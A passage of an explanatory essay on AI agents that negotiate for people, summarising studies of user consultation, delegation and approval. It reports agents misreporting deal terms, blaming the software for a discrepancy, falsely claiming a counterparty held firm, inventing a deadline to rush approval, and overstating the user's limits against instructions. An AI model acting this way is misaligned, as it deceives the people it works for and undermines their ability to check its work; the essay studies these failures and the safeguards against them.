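| Question during bargaining | "The buyer wants the lock too. Do you need it?" | A changed limit or an unforeseen issue |
| Approval of the final deal | "$480, collection on Friday. Do you agree?" | An unwanted agreement |

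Asking a person to approve the final deal is a poor way to catch an agent's mistake about how much each issue matters to them. Suppose the job candidate's agent overrates salary and brings back $70,000 with one day at home. The deal is worth 0.4 to the candidate and the present job is worth 0.3, so the candidate approves. The candidate never hears about $60,000 with three days at home, which is worth 0.6 and which the employer would also have preferred. Final approval stops deals that are worse than no deal, but most other deals get through even when a better one was possible. The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking at the start whether the candidate would give up $10,000 for two more days at home.

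People need to be able to interrupt their agents during a negotiation as well as answer their questions, because an agent needs something to prompt a question. When the furniture restorer asks for the refrigerated cabinet, the florist's agent has a reason to check whether the florist needs one. But the agent selling the bicycle couldn't learn from the talks that its owner is no longer moving abroad and can now wait for a better price.

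### What a user adds

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured what changes when an agent can talk to its user as it bargains. Eight models played seven negotiation games, each against a copy of itself. One of the two agents had a user to talk to in half of the 11,200 runs, and neither did in the rest. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra played this user, who gave guidance at the start, answered the agent's questions and approved or rejected the final deal. The user could not see the messages between the two agents.

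Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. One gave real guidance at the start and then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". The other passed on its preferences word for word, left everything else to the agent and approved any deal.

| User's part | Change in payout | Games with misconduct toward the user | Games with misconduct toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
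| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening consultation only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Each payout change is a percentage of the highest average payout either side reached in that game. For example, the side with an active user gained 25.9% when two players divided $100. If the two roles were equally strong and every game ended in a deal, that side's average payout would rise from $50 to about $67.

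The gains from consulting a user came in the five games where players haggled over a single number, such as the price of a bicycle or a freelancer's hourly rate. The average gain in those games ranged from 1.4% to 35.8%. In the other two games, the players divided camping supplies or a collection of books, hats and balls, and both could gain by trading items they valued less for items they valued more. Consulting a user made no detectable difference in these two games. In a game over price alone, two sides with equally helpful users could not both do better unless the users' help saved deals that would otherwise have failed.

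Neither the preference information nor the user's final approval explains why agents did better with a user to consult. The agents without a user had the preferences in their prompts from the start, while the agents with one had to ask. In a further test on four of the models, having a user to consult raised payouts by 24.0%. The gain was 24.2% when the agent could also see the preferences directly, and 22.5% when the user did not have final approval.

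The most likely explanation is that the user was coaching the agent. In one game over camping supplies, the user told the agent to open by asking for all the firewood and most of the food, and to concede water first. The prompt for an agent without a user listed what each item was worth but included no such plan. Agents with a user also bargained for longer, making 5.0 offers on average compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and in six of the seven games they conceded in smaller steps.

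Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 19.0%, as would be expected if advice from a capable model helps weaker agents most. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance. But agents run on GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% when the same model played the user, so a second round of thinking about tactics may be enough to help. The quality of the advice also matters. In the division of $100, three agent models gained an average of 10.8% when Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and 24.9% when Terra did.

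A person who has never thought about opening offers might give an agent much less help than Terra did. If coaching explains the gain, a principal could get much of the benefit by putting a bargaining plan in the original prompt. The opening consultation is close to doing that, and it produced half of the gain across all eight models and about three quarters of it among the four.

### Agents that mislead their own users

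Pan and colleagues looked for three kinds of misconduct toward the user: false or incomplete reports, claims that the agent had done something it had not, and urgency without any basis. They call all three misaligned behaviour, but the term includes honest mistakes. False or incomplete reports were by far the most common, occurring in 13.0% of games.

The 14.3% average combines very different rates across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in 50.0% of games and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average is about 9%. These rates are approximate because another language model counted the cases. Pan and colleagues compared its labels with one researcher's for 20 negotiations and found good but imperfect agreement.

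An agent without a user has nobody to mislead, so the 14.3% can't show that a user's presence makes agents less honest. Better evidence is that misconduct toward the counterparty rose from 2.6% without a user to 5.5% with one. Most of the rise came from false statements about the negotiation. For instance, one agent said that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Negotiations with a user ran longer, which gave agents more opportunities for misconduct, but this accounts for only about a third of the rise.

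Agents that misbehaved earned no more than those that didn't, which suggests the misbehavior was more accidental than deliberate. An agent that holds two conversations at once may confuse them. That could also explain why even a passive user raised the rate of misbehavior, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Agents with a user were also more likely to present a flexible wish as a fixed demand, doing so in 17.4% of games compared with 2.9% without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterparty that the figure was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues don't count overstating a demand this way as misconduct, because it can be a legitimate tactic. In this case, though, the user had ruled it out, and across the games the tactic was only weakly related to better results.

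### Adviser, coach or delegate

The users in that study were simulated, so they couldn't show how much control real people want. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip colour had a different private value to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random.

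Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model recommended a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move that the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three members of a group had the same kind of help, and each could play any turn without it.

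| Help available | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. The surplus is measured as a share of the largest total the group could have reached, and is compared with the average of 0.537 in 72 earlier groups that had no AI. Only the delegate's effect is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), and it is no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The experiment therefore shows clearly that people preferred the adviser, but only suggests that they would have done better with the delegate.

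Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. People who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Only 30% of people changed their own offers after hearing from the coach, and people almost never changed a decision to accept or decline. Trades that began with an AI offer created more combined value on average than trades people proposed unaided, but the difference was statistically significant only in the adviser games.

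The trade figures fit this explanation poorly. In the adviser games, players completed 158 trades that began with AI help, worth 3.20 on average to the two traders combined. In the delegate games they completed 160, worth 3.29. Filtering can't have lost the players much value if the results were so similar. Almost 90% of the difference in total value between the two sets of games came from trades that people proposed by themselves, which were more numerous and more valuable when a delegate was available.

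Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bold offers improved the whole market, but they acknowledge that good bargainers may have chosen to play without it. Groups with a delegate scored about 0.62, compared with 0.595 for simulated all-AI groups, even though people made about half the proposals themselves. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that human involvement only lowered scores.

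The adviser and the coach were also at a disadvantage because the model took about 11 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, and players then had to read its advice and act on it in the time left.

Many of those who chose the adviser said they liked staying in control. Whether that preference leaves people worse off depends partly on whether they need control to correct the AI. Players in this game did not, because the researchers had assigned every chip a value and the AI could not misunderstand what a player wanted. A job candidate who gives up control loses the chance to notice that the agent has given salary too much weight. Some players may also have made trades smaller because they preferred an even exchange, which the study measured as lost surplus.

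As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues propose a delegate with a veto window. The agent prepares a deal, shows it to the person with its reasons, and goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. They haven't tested it, and they point out that a person who feels obliged to check every deal would benefit less from delegating. Silence also doesn't always mean approval, since the person may have been asleep.

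### Preferences that appear along the way

Chip values stayed fixed throughout each game, whereas real preferences often emerge or change while an agent is working. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark, tests this with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-planning tasks for simulated users. Someone booking a flight to New York may forget to mention the dates, be flexible about layovers, or have a budget too low for any available flight. They may realise they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it.

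The table gives the scores of the strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| The user's preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, but not mentioned at first | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to meet, so the user must settle for something else | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by something the agent shows the user | 0.23 | 0.65 |

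The scores for flexible preferences overstate how well the agents did, because an agent gets partial credit even for a preference it fails to meet. Claude satisfied every preference in 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Direct questions don't help much with triggered preferences, because the user doesn't have them yet. A florist who is asked to list priorities may never think of a refrigerated cabinet, but might claim it as soon as she sees a full description of the storeroom. An agent can therefore learn something by showing the user a complete offer early, even one it doesn't intend to accept.

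*ACCORD* also tests a remedy for agents that ask too little. Before every step, the agent had to state whether it was unsure what the user wanted and needed to ask. This did not improve results overall. On the travel tasks, Claude sent 7.5 messages per task instead of 4.5, and its score went from 0.810 to 0.816. Weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed every travel task without this requirement but only 57% with it.

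Making an agent decide whether to ask doesn't help it work out which question to ask. The index rule for costly questions at least weighs each question against its cost, but it considers only known deals, so it misses any issue nobody has thought of.

### Asking for approval before every deal

If agents can't reliably tell when to ask, a principal could insist on approving everything. An agent's model of its principal is always incomplete, and the agent can't find the errors by checking its own records. A signed contract is hard to undo, and pausing before signing usually does little harm. The man with two snowboards could have refused the second in a few seconds if his agent had asked.

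But those seconds add up. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's deals is a mistake that would cost its principal $20, and checking a deal takes two minutes of time worth $30 an hour. Each check costs $1 and saves $1 on average, provided the principal catches every mistake. If the principal catches only half, checking loses 50 cents per deal. But if each mistake would cost $2,000, a check that catches half of them still costs $1 and saves $50 on average. Asking for approval therefore makes sense for a job or a car, but it would cancel much of the benefit of delegating small purchases like those in Anthropic's office market.

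Principals may also approve whatever the agent shows them. Someone who has approved 19 good deals has little reason to read the twentieth carefully, and the agent's wording can discourage careful reading. In one of Pan and colleagues' games, an agent recommended a deal and said it would go ahead unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit. The user agreed. Principals can also overrule good advice, as some of the people trading chips probably did.

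The third difficulty is that an agent can misreport the offer it wants approved. In another game, the counterparty offered two hats and kept the books and the ball. The agent told its user that the offer was both hats and the ball, and the user said to accept it. When the agent asked for final approval, the software attached the actual terms. According to its private reasoning, the agent had noticed its mistake by then, but it blamed the system for the discrepancy and asked the user to approve the version with the ball. The user compared the two versions and refused.

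That safeguard worked because the lie was about the terms. In a third game, the user told the agent to offer $42 and to accept the counterparty's demand for $43 only if the counterparty insisted. The agent accepted $43 without offering $42, then reported that the counterparty had held firm. The attached terms were correct, so they gave the user no reason for suspicion, and the user approved.

The user would have needed the record of the negotiation to catch that kind of lie. Pan and colleagues tried giving users the full transcript, and the rate of misconduct toward them hardly changed (13.9% against 13.4%). Transcripts could still be useful, because the rate includes the agents' false reports whether or not the user detected them. Removing the approval step lowered the rate to 4.3%, probably because the agent then had fewer occasions to report anything. Users would gain little from that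 change, since the agent would commit them to deals they hadn't seen.

Software can supply the facts that the principal needs and the agent might get wrong: the exact terms, the best offer the agent turned down, and the last few offers from each side. It can also enforce the pause for consultation, which matters because agents in Liu's benchmark sometimes accepted offers they were supposed to ask about first.

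Being easy to reach can also weaken the principal's position. Schelling's board of directors got its price because nobody could ask it for a further concession. A buyer who knows that the agent can message the bicycle's owner can tell it to ask whether the owner would accept $430.

### Anthropic's reported work on checking back

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. Summaries of the report by Colliander and 凤凰网 attribute this to anonymous sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company is reportedly also working on norms for negotiation between models, including how to make an agent wary enough of other agents without making it paranoid.

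Anthropic has reportedly explored the idea of a document that the user signs to confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. A signature would make the agent's authority clearer, but the user would still give the instructions only once, so they could go out of date. The document would be more useful if it also stated when the agent must check with the user, for instance before it agrees to include the lock with the bicycle.
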